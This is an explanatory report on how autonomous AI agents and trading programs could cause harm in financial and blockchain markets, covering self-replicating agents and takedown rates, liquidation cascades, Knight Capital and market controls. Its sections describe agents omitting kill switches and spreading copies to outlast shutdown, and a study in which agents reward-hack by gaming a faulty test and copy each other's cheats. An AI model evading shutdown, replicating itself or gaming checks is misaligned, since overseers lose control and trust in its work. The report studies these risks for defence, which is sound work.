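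Smart contracts make it easier for an agent to find helpers. A contract automatically pays whoever meets its conditions, so a supplier does not have to trust the buyer. People might sell the agent computing power without knowing that the customer is software, and criminals might carry out a task for a bounty they know the contract will pay.

Marino and Juels discuss the objection that these are familiar blockchain harms, now carried out by an agent. People have already run the pyramid scheme in their example. Forsage, which began as smart contracts on Ethereum in 2020, took in more than $300 million, and its founders kept promoting it after regulators in the Philippines and Montana ordered them to stop. Tornado Cash is as hard to shut down as anything an agent might deploy, and the operator of the seven Ethereum bots is equally hard to identify.

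Marino and Juels reply that AI agents can operate in large numbers, make mistakes, pursue goals nobody gave them, seek resources as a means to something else, and develop dangerous abilities. They argue that the novelty lies in combining these properties with blockchains.

AI agents differ from existing software partly in degree, since criminals already run software in large numbers and ordinary bugs have destroyed fortunes on blockchains. Unintended goals make a bigger difference. The people behind Forsage, Tornado Cash and the sandwich bots wanted the money or believed in the project, and they could go to prison. The US government charged 11 people over Forsage in 2022. People also want to spend what they make, so most of them eventually use an exchange that has their name on file. If an agent ran a scheme its operator had not intended, punishing the operator might come too late to deter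 anyone, and the agent would not fear prison or need to cash out for personal spending.

This supports a narrower claim than Marino and Juels make. The blockchain harms are old, but agents could cause them without any person choosing to, which would make the threat of punishment less effective. There is little evidence of this so far. The mishaps they cite, such as the agent that accidentally gave away $450,000, mostly hurt the agents' own side. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that their argument is weaker where a blockchain is less private or less permanent than its reputation suggests, for example if it can be rolled back.

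### What an agent needs to keep running

A smart contract needs no host of its own. Every computer that maintains the ledger stores the contract and runs it, and whoever calls the contract pays for this through the transaction fee. The contract therefore keeps working even if its author has disappeared and its balance is zero. To remove it, someone would have to bring down the network or persuade most of its operators to change their software. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have failed repeatedly.

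But a smart contract does nothing until somebody calls it, and it can only do what its code specifies. A language model can handle situations its developers didn't anticipate, but it needs billions of calculations for every word it produces, and having thousands of computers on a blockchain all repeat them would be far too expensive. An agent that relies on a language model therefore has to run on a particular machine, which somebody owns.

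Most agents depend on two suppliers. A hosting company runs the program that keeps the agent's notes and operates its tools, and a model provider gives it access to a language model. Either company can close the agent's account. An agent can do without the model provider by running its own copy of a model with published weights, but it then needs much more powerful computers, which it usually has to rent. Some hosts and resellers of model access accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could pay them without a bank account, but they can still switch it off. Sealing the agent's key in a trusted execution environment does not prevent a shutdown, because the machine still needs power.

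The pyramid scheme in Marino and Juels's example would keep running after the agent's host closed its account and the agent stopped. Anyone shutting down an agent therefore also has to find any contracts it left behind. Marino and Juels suggest research into kill switches for contracts that agents deploy, so that a named person could close them later. A kill switch has to be in the code from the start, and an agent could leave it out to keep its contract running unless its tools required one.

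### Copies and removals

An agent could become less dependent on any single host by running copies of itself on several. Qu and colleagues state the condition for this to keep it going as a comparison of two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which working copies start, and the right side is the rate at which hosts and others remove them. Failed attempts to start a copy do not count.

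Suppose each copy of an agent starts another every ten days and survives for 20 days, on average. The number of copies then grows by about 5% a day, and ten copies become about 200 in two months. If hosts find copies faster and cut their average life to five days, the number shrinks by about 10% a day, from 200 back to ten within a month. Hosts would only have to keep removing copies faster than new ones appeared, even if they didn't catch every copy straight away.

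A growing line of copies can still die out by chance while it is small. If each copy starts others and disappears independently of the rest, the probability of dying out is the removal rate divided by the starting rate, raised to the power of the initial number of copies. With the slower removals in the example, a line that begins with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, while a line that begins with ten has a chance of about one in a thousand, so early detection matters a lot.

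Real copies of an agent would not be independent of each other, because they would probably use the same model, run similar code and pay in similar ways. A model provider that learned to recognise one could cut off many on the same day. The copies would also have to earn enough to cover their running costs. At one dollar an hour each, 200 copies would cost $4,800 a day, and many copies doing the same work would compete with each other for customers.

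Qu and colleagues expect that hosts, platforms and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent could spread across several companies and countries. They add that even rare programs can do serious damage, as early computer viruses did. Their own condition is more hopeful, however, because it implies that if removals stay ahead of new copies, the agents die out rather than persist in low numbers, at least until someone launches another.

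How an agent's copies share money affects who can stop them. If they all draw on one wallet that the developer also controls, the developer can hold them back by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns, the developer has neither income nor control. Each copy could also keep its own wallet but pay part of its surplus into a shared one, which would give the developer an income but no easy way to cut off the money a copy needs to run. Qu and colleagues think the arrangements that pay the developer will come first, because most people who build such agents will want to profit. Investigators could then trace the payments to the developer.

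Developers and government institutes test models for the skills an agent would need to copy itself, such as renting a server, obtaining a model's weights, and installing an agent that can repeat the process. Models have become much better at the separate steps, and in some experiments agents have produced working copies on machines researchers had prepared. Getting past identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods have proved harder. These tests are better evidence of how fast an agent could start copies than of how fast hosts would remove them, because researchers usually don't include anyone trying to shut the copies down.

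## Cascading failures among automated traders

In a cascade, one automated action triggers others, so the total harm exceeds the first shock. Losses among trading programs can grow in the same way as copies of an AI agent, which multiply if each copy starts more than one other before somebody removes it. A large loss is not a cascade if the program harms only its own operator, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

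Two other events can look like a cascade on a price chart. In a common shock, all the programs react to the same news. If a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates and a thousand bots sell, each would have sold without the others. In a withdrawal, the programs that normally steady a market stop trading, and ordinary orders then move the price much further than usual. Cutting the links between traders can stop a cascade but not a common shock. A withdrawal ends only when somebody is willing to trade again. Many crashes involve more than one of these.

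### The branching ratio

Many cascades start with borrowed money. Traders buy on credit, and an exchange or lending platform sells their holdings once the price has fallen far enough to endanger the loan. The sale pushes the price down further, which can force the next sale. The branching ratio, written λ, is the average amount of further forced selling that one unit of forced selling causes. If the first shock is V₀, the next round is λV₀, the one after that λ²V₀, and so on. For any ratio below one, the rounds add up to:

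V = V₀ ÷ (1 − λ)

The table follows a first shock of $100 million at two different ratios.

| | Ratio of 0.12 | Ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First shock | $100 million | $100 million |
| Next round | $12 million | $80 million |
| Round after that | $1.4 million | $64 million |
| All later rounds | $0.2 million | $256 million |
| Total | $113.6 million | $500 million |

At a ratio of 0.12 the cascade adds little to the selling, while at 0.8 it causes four fifths of it. Small changes in the ratio also matter more when it is high. Adding 0.05 to the lower ratio increases the total by about $7 million, compared with $167 million for the higher one. The formula stops working at a ratio of one or more, because each round is then at least as large as the last. The selling continues until the borrowed positions run out or new buyers arrive.

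### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) attributes the crash to algorithms with similar rules that began acting in unison and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Detailed reconstructions give a more complicated explanation.

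According to a September 2010 report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traders were already nervous on May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another because there were few other buyers. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

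Passing contracts back and forth raised the volume of trading, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken the company more than five hours. Offers to buy the contract shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning, and in the same few seconds the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to place orders, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

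The trouble in individual shares lasted longer and came mainly from firms withdrawing from the market. Many had set their programs to stop when prices moved too sharply. With the market makers gone, some sell orders met only placeholder bids of one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), they conclude that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These firms kept buying and selling in small amounts and never held enough to absorb the fund company's sale. The cascade therefore needed a seller that treated volume as a sign of willing buyers and a group of traders who produced volume without wanting to hold anything, but it did not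 need a faulty program, or even similar ones. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with sell orders he never meant to carry out, and researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed.

### MakerDAO's missing bidders

MakerDAO is a lending platform on Ethereum that issues a stablecoin, DAI, to people who deposit ether and other tokens. In early 2020 it auctioned the deposits backing failing loans. Bots offered DAI for each lot, and a bid won if nobody topped it within ten minutes. The design assumed that several bots would always compete.

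On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic hit financial markets, ether lost more than a third of its value in a day. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2022) shows that date as one of the peaks in MakerDAO liquidations. So many people tried to move money at once that Ethereum's transaction fees shot up. Many bots offered fees that were now too low, so their bids got stuck, and others ran out of DAI to bid with. A few operators noticed that they had no competition and won about $8 million worth of ether by bidding nothing or almost nothing.

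Borrowers would normally have got back whatever collateral remained after a penalty, but they got nothing. MakerDAO's deposits fell several million dollars short of covering the DAI in circulation, and it filled the gap by selling newly created tokens. Each bot had its own operator and code, but they failed together because they all depended on the same congested network.

MakerDAO lengthened its auctions and in 2021 replaced them with a kind in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Bots can also pay with flash loans, so they no longer need a stock of DAI. Other platforms, such as Aave, offer liquidators a fixed discount instead of an auction, and many bots were active there during the crash of 10 October 2025. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) counted 53 liquidators that day on Aave's Base version alone and 886 liquidations on its Arbitrum version. Base and Arbitrum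 are both secondary networks of Ethereum.

### How exchanges close losing positions

The crash of October 2025 centred on perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Every contract has a long side, which gains when the price rises, and a short side, which gains when it falls. Traders put up only part of a contract's value, known as margin. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to take a $10,000 long position. A 10% fall would wipe out the margin, so the exchange sells the position earlier, say after a 9% fall, which is called a liquidation. If it sells at no more than 10% below the starting price, the margin covers the whole loss.

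Now suppose the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell. The position has lost $1,200, but the trader put up only $1,000. The exchange still owes the traders on the short side their full gain, and it normally covers the missing $200 from an insurance fund. When the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, closing winning traders' positions at a price that covers the shortfall. Most exchanges rank the winners by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage (the size of the position relative to the trader's own money) and start at the top. Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges with this rule.

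All these steps are automatic. The first two can feed a cascade because the exchange sells at any price, and its sales may push other traders past their limits. Auto-deleveraging instead cancels a losing position against a winning one, without sending an order to the order book.

### October 2025

On 10 October 2025 the US government announced, without warning, a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Within a few hours, exchanges force-closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026). No earlier episode was close to that size. The announcement was a shock that affected traders all at once, and researchers can rarely measure how much the forced sales added to it, because most exchanges keep their liquidation records private.

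Hyperliquid is an exception because it runs on its own blockchain and publishes every forced trade. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) used these records to estimate the branching ratio during the crash. Forced sales on the order book totaled $644 million in the first half-hour and $733 million over the whole episode, which lasted nearly 16 hours. If the first figure is the initial shock, the amplification is 733 ÷ 644, or 1.14, and the branching ratio is about 0.12.

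That calculation depends heavily on what counts as the first shock. Some of the selling in the tenth minute may well have been a reaction to selling in the first. If half of the $644 million was such a reaction, the same formula would give a ratio of 0.56. Garcia Seuma therefore also calculated the ratio by combining the effect of selling on the price with the effect of the price on forced selling. During the first half-hour, $100 million of forced sales was associated with a price fall of about 0.33%, and a fall of that size set off another $19.5 million of forced sales. This gives a ratio of 0.195, the highest at any stage. But it is an average over a period when prices were moving by several percent, so it could hide a brief spike.

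By the end of the evening, the ratio had fallen to 0.03 because most of the vulnerable positions were already gone. It fell even though so many traders had withdrawn their offers that a dollar of selling moved the price more than 20 times as far as it had the day before.

Hyperliquid's rules also held the ratio down. The exchange has a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions when the order book cannot absorb them. Sales that never reach the book do not push the price down, so they do not trigger more forced sales. After the crash began, the backstop took 62.6% of all forced selling, in addition to the $733 million that reached the book. In the worst minute, Hyperliquid force-sold $641 million, of which only $64 million went through the book. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a backstop would show higher ratios.

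### Why one exchange cannot settle it

Forced selling could have had a large effect on the market as a whole even if the ratio on Hyperliquid was low, because arbitrage bots keep prices on different exchanges close together. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance and cause liquidations there, which can lower the price on Hyperliquid again.

In a hypothetical market with two exchanges, each dollar of forced selling on either one causes 12 cents more on the same exchange and 40 cents on the other. The combined ratio is 0.52, so an initial shock of $100 million grows to $208 million. Measuring only the effect within each exchange would give a ratio of 0.12 and an expected total of $114 million. Garcia Seuma accepts that the result does not settle whether selling is amplified between exchanges and calls for a measurement across the whole network, but Binance and most of its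 rivals do not publish the data needed for one. The Hyperliquid study also uses bitcoin's price levels, and smaller coins, many of which fell much further that night, may have had higher ratios.

The branching ratio has not proved useful as a warning sign either. Across 157 falls in bitcoin's price, Garcia Seuma found that the ratio estimated beforehand did not predict how much the fall would grow. Other warning signs did no better. Before five of the seven big crashes between 2022 and 2025, bitcoin's price became slower to settle after small disturbances, which some physicists regard as a sign of approaching instability. The other two crashes, including the one in October 2025, followed sudden news about tariffs.

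### Who paid for the deleveraging

Hyperliquid's insurance was not enough to cover the shortfall, so the exchange ran about 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. Chitra calculates that it closed $2.1 billion of positions in those 12 minutes and took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than it needed. In a follow-up paper, *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues replayed the event with other rules and found one that would have cut the excess to $3 million.

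Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* that the exchange was reducing positions rather than simply sharing losses. If it closes a short position at a fair market price, the trader keeps the gain so far and loses only the chance of more. They cite an analysis by Jia and colleagues, which found that Hyperliquid had closed the short positions near the bottom of the market. Prices then recovered, so many of the affected traders did better than if they had kept their positions.

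The disagreement is about what the traders would otherwise have had. Chitra compares the profits that Hyperliquid removed with the shortfall at the time, whereas Jia and colleagues look at what happened to prices afterwards. An exchange cannot know during a crash that prices will recover, which favours Chitra's approach for judging the rule. But Chitra acknowledges in later versions of the paper that the real system reduces contracts, while the theory is about reducing wealth, so it is hard to interpret the $45 million as money taken from anyone.

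Both sides think Hyperliquid's ranking could be better. Campbell and colleagues show that it tended to close accounts completely, with little regard for how much risk they carried. They propose reducing the most leveraged positions first, and only until their leverage matches that of the next most leveraged. They also warn against judging each position separately when a trader uses one to offset another. A firm that owns a coin and has a matching short position is protected if the price falls. If the exchange closes the short, the firm loses that protection and may sell the coin elsewhere, so auto-deleveraging can stop a cascade on one exchange and still pass some of the selling on to others.

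### The shared-model argument

Financial regulators worry that AI would make such episodes worse because many firms would rely on the same few models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies. The FSB (2025) warns that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. According to A-Team Insight, the board advises supervisors to watch for common data and models that could lead firms to herd, or trade alike, though it admits that a lack of data makes such correlations hard to monitor. In August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI, in a letter summarised by the FSB (2026).

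Outages at AI companies have so far interrupted the programming of blockchain bots but not their trading. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compared a list of AI outages with five million arbitrage, sandwich and liquidation transactions on Ethereum. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer operators released new bot contracts, but existing arbitrage and sandwich bots traded as usual. Language models take seconds to answer, which is far too slow for bots that must act within milliseconds. If firms let language models trade, an outage could make many of them withdraw at the same moment, just as congestion kept MakerDAO's bidders from bidding.

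### Whether AI traders act alike

If traders make independent mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out when there are enough traders. Shared mistakes do not. Ross and colleagues express this with a formula for the variance of the average error of N traders:

Variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors. The first term shrinks as the number of traders, N, grows, but the second remains.

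To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market and asked each what it would trade. They then removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remainders were more alike among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging the remainders across models, however many were used, would have removed no more than about half of the variance of a single model's. Buying models from several suppliers would therefore help less than regulators might hope. The remainders include sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions as well as error.

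The researchers let copies of one model trade against programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up only of language models, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the worst of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

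The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow bad advice. The experiment is also an example of a common shock, because every agent received the false information directly and did not need to learn it from another agent's trades.

Experiments on whether AI traders copy others give mixed results. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four language models a laboratory test that economists had earlier run with 32 finance professionals. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what others have traded, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models followed their own hint between 61% and 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Earlier trades led the models to ignore their hint in at most 9% of decisions, versus about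 20% for the professionals. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the models followed others where this was profitable, but still tended to favour their own hints.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found much more copying when agents recommended songs. They ran 13 models in groups of 720 agents who could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. With the songs in random order, group choices differed from independent choices about nine times as much as they had among people in an earlier, similar experiment. When the list put popular songs first, the difference was about four times as large as among people. Early luck determined which songs became most popular, and the groups were worse than people at correcting themselves later. More capable models were less prone to this, and GPT-5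 came close to the human result when popular songs were listed first.

A song has no true value that an agent can work out, which probably explains part of the difference from Hansen and Lee's trading test. Better models traded more alike in one study and copied less in the other. These findings are compatible because models can reach the same answer without copying each other. As models improve, copying may become less of a problem while they become more likely to all make the same mistake. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

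*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding matters most. Investigators might also struggle to explain a crash caused by AI traders. Regulators could reconstruct the Flash Crash because exchanges had recorded the orders and the fund company's program followed a simple rule. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no study of language-model traders that recorded everything needed to reconstruct one decision.

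### Runs among AI agents

A bank run is closer to a true cascade than the trading experiments, because each withdrawal leaves the remaining depositors worse off. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of the same language model. Over 12 rounds, each depositor could stay or withdraw. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash, then by selling assets at a discount. It would have survived if the depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of the simulations, including every simulation with four of the seven models tested. In a similar experiment, lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans, and 83% of the simulations ended in default.

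The 77% failure rate is not a forecast for real banks, because the researchers deliberately set the bank's finances near the point between survival and failure, and the depositors could not talk to one another. The effects of the remedies are more informative. The failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members made a binding commitment to keep their money in the bank. Promises helped only if many agents made them early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank. Paying depositors to stay was less effective than letting them organise themselves.

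### Cheating that spreads

AI agents that work together can also pass on bad behaviour directly rather than through prices or bank balances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were instructed to report an impossible task and not to use tricks such as returning the answer the faulty test expected.

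Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, in which an automatic check had marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating was less common when the cheat was marked as rejected, but it didn't stop. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission, but a visible cheat also shows other agents how to do it, which would explain why they copied rejected ones.

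Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each to cheat in every round. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without any mark of acceptance. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rules, so the cheating did not carry over.

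OpenAI's models and two small open models copied accepted cheats, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed network might therefore limit the spread of cheating better than one built on a single susceptible model, though Vaid did not test this. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. A trading team has a similar weakness if its shared records show that a trade was profitable but not that it broke a risk limit, though nobody has run the experiment with trading agents.

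Warnings worked best before the check had approved a cheat. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unmarked cheat. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 with two warnings. In another test, the record already showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents copied it despite the warning.

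## Exchanges as a point of control

A point of control is a service that an agent must pass through and whose provider can identify, limit or stop it. Four questions show how much control such a service really offers:

- How much of the activity passes through it?
- Can the provider recognise a harmful agent?
- Can the provider act in time?
- How much does it cost an agent to go round it?

Stock exchanges do well on the first and last questions. Only members and subscribers can send orders to a US exchange, so a program that trades shares there must be run by one of these firms or send its orders through one, usually a broker. The other two are harder, as the trading firm Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012.

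### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight took part in about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router went wrong.

SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had started it.

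In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, the setting on an order that determines which function the router runs. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

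From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read these messages, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

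Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

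Knight had checks at earlier stages but no adequate check between the router and the market. A simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have exceeded the limit in about a second, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The firm relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. It also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

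Ten months earlier, one of Knight's desks had accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

The operators had the authority and ability to switch the router off, and it did nothing to prevent this. They still took 45 minutes to stop it because they tried to diagnose the problem first. When a program makes 1,500 trades a second, a person can act in time only if an automatic limit has already stopped it.

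### Limits in the path of an order

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required such limits. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates. It must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

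Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and already has $9 million in shares and unfilled orders. If its program tries to buy another $2 million of shares, the broker's software rejects the order before it reaches the exchange. Unfilled orders must count because a fast program could otherwise send hundreds of them before the first trade used up any of the limit. Knight's position limits did not count unfilled orders. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

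The European Union sets out its requirements in more detail under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. The table shows the controls an order passes through under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers trading firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which covers exchanges.

| Stage | Control | How it works |
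|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Testing | The firm tests the algorithm away from the live market, a designated person approves it, and the firm caps its orders, positions and number of markets |
| Before an order leaves the firm | Pre-trade limits | Software blocks orders with an extreme price, value or size, and stops a flood of messages |
| While the algorithm runs | Throttle | After a set number of repeated executions, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff restarts it |
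| While the algorithm runs | Monitoring | Staff receive an alert within five seconds of unexpected activity |
| In an emergency | Kill switch | The firm cancels any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange |
| At the exchange | Limits on members | The exchange caps the number of orders each member can send per second |
| At the exchange | Volatility controls | The exchange restricts or pauses trading when prices move too far |

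A throttle is the control best suited to Knight's failure, because Power Peg kept repeating the same action. A kill switch alone would have done less, because it only cancels unfilled orders and Knight's losses came from completed trades. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, still considers a kill switch essential when an algorithm is not behaving as expected.

Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's own trading code. EU rules make the broker run every such order through limits that only the broker can set, even if the client has its own limits. The broker must also be able to tell its clients apart and cut off any one of them. A client that put an AI agent in charge of its trading would therefore face a second set of limits, which the agent could not change.

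Firms do not always apply these controls well. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, European regulators examined how firms were using pre-trade limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such limits, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust." The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override. A hard block must also prevent a trader from getting a forbidden order through by splitting it into smaller ones. An AI agent told to complete a large purchase might try smaller orders after a rejection, without intending to evade the block.

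Neither MiFID II nor its detailed rules on algorithmic trading specifically mention AI. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations of a model could add up to a major change in behaviour that nobody has tested. ESMA's guidance is not binding, but firms remain responsible for an algorithm even if they bought it.

All these limits respond to the size, price and number of orders, not the purpose of a trade. They are well suited to stopping a runaway program, but an agent building up money for a harmful purpose through modest, sensible trades would pass them all.

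### Why Regulation AT failed

In December 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required risk controls at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange, and made some firms register with the CFTC for the first time. It would also have given CFTC staff access to trading firms' source code without a subpoena. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, firms would have had to keep repositories of the code for inspection.

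Source code contains a trading firm's strategy, and a leak could make that strategy worthless. A subpoena lets the firm challenge a demand before handing anything over. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Chief Counsel Petal Walker Discusses Reg AT's Source Code Proposal* estimated that perhaps 90% to 95% of the rule had at least a fair amount of support, while the source-code provision was universally criticized. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016, reducing the levels of control from three to two and changing the source-code terms, but the opposition continued.

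In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to abandon all of Regulation AT. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) cites objections to the source code provision, which one commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called "likely unconstitutional", as well as to registration, overlapping controls and cost. The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that exchanges understood their own systems better than the agency did, and that a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would soon be out of date. The CFTC instead proposed three short principles that left the choice of controls to the exchanges.

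Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawing Regulation AT, pointed to autumn 2019, when the data generated by Eurodollar futures trading reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought compulsory limits could have prevented the surge. Tarbert's supporters could reply that the exchange had dealt with it without the regulation.

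Inspectors would learn less from an AI agent's source code than from an ordinary trading bot's. The code around a language model shows which tools the agent has and what limits its developer has set, but not what the agent will buy, which depends on the model's billions of weights and on whatever the agent reads. Inspectors could learn more by testing the agent, and an exchange can limit the agent's orders without understanding how it works.

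### Do trading halts calm markets?

Price bands and halts apply to everyone in a market, so exchanges can use them without working out who is causing the trouble. For most large US shares, a band prevents trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally pauses the entire stock market for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

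A trading halt gives buyers time to find out what is happening and bring in money. The best-known example in favour of halts is the five-second pause during the Flash Crash, after which the price began to recover. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts so they are not stuck with their shares. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this concern. A new rule paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the market fell 5%, reopened after the pause and was down 7% within minutes. The same thing happened on 7 January, and trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to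 sell immediately.

The US market, where the thresholds are further apart, halted trading four times in March 2020. The S&P 500 did not reach the second threshold on any of those days. This suggests that a rush towards the next threshold is not inevitable, but it does not prove that the halts helped. Halts occur only on days that are already bad, and nobody can observe the same day without one. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing instead used a mathematical model and found that a halt rule can increase volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold.

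A short, unexpected pause is therefore easier to defend than a long one that traders can predict. Trading programs could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can track the distance to a threshold continuously and sell within milliseconds. Halts work best when they cover every place where an asset trades. Crypto markets have no common halt, so if one exchange paused trading in bitcoin, bots could keep trading it on the others.

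### Crypto exchanges and ordinary money

Because a centralised crypto exchange holds its customers' money, it can refuse an order, freeze an account or hold back a withdrawal, much as a bank can. A decentralised exchange has no accounts to freeze. The company behind it can block an address from its website, but a bot can call the exchange's smart contracts directly.

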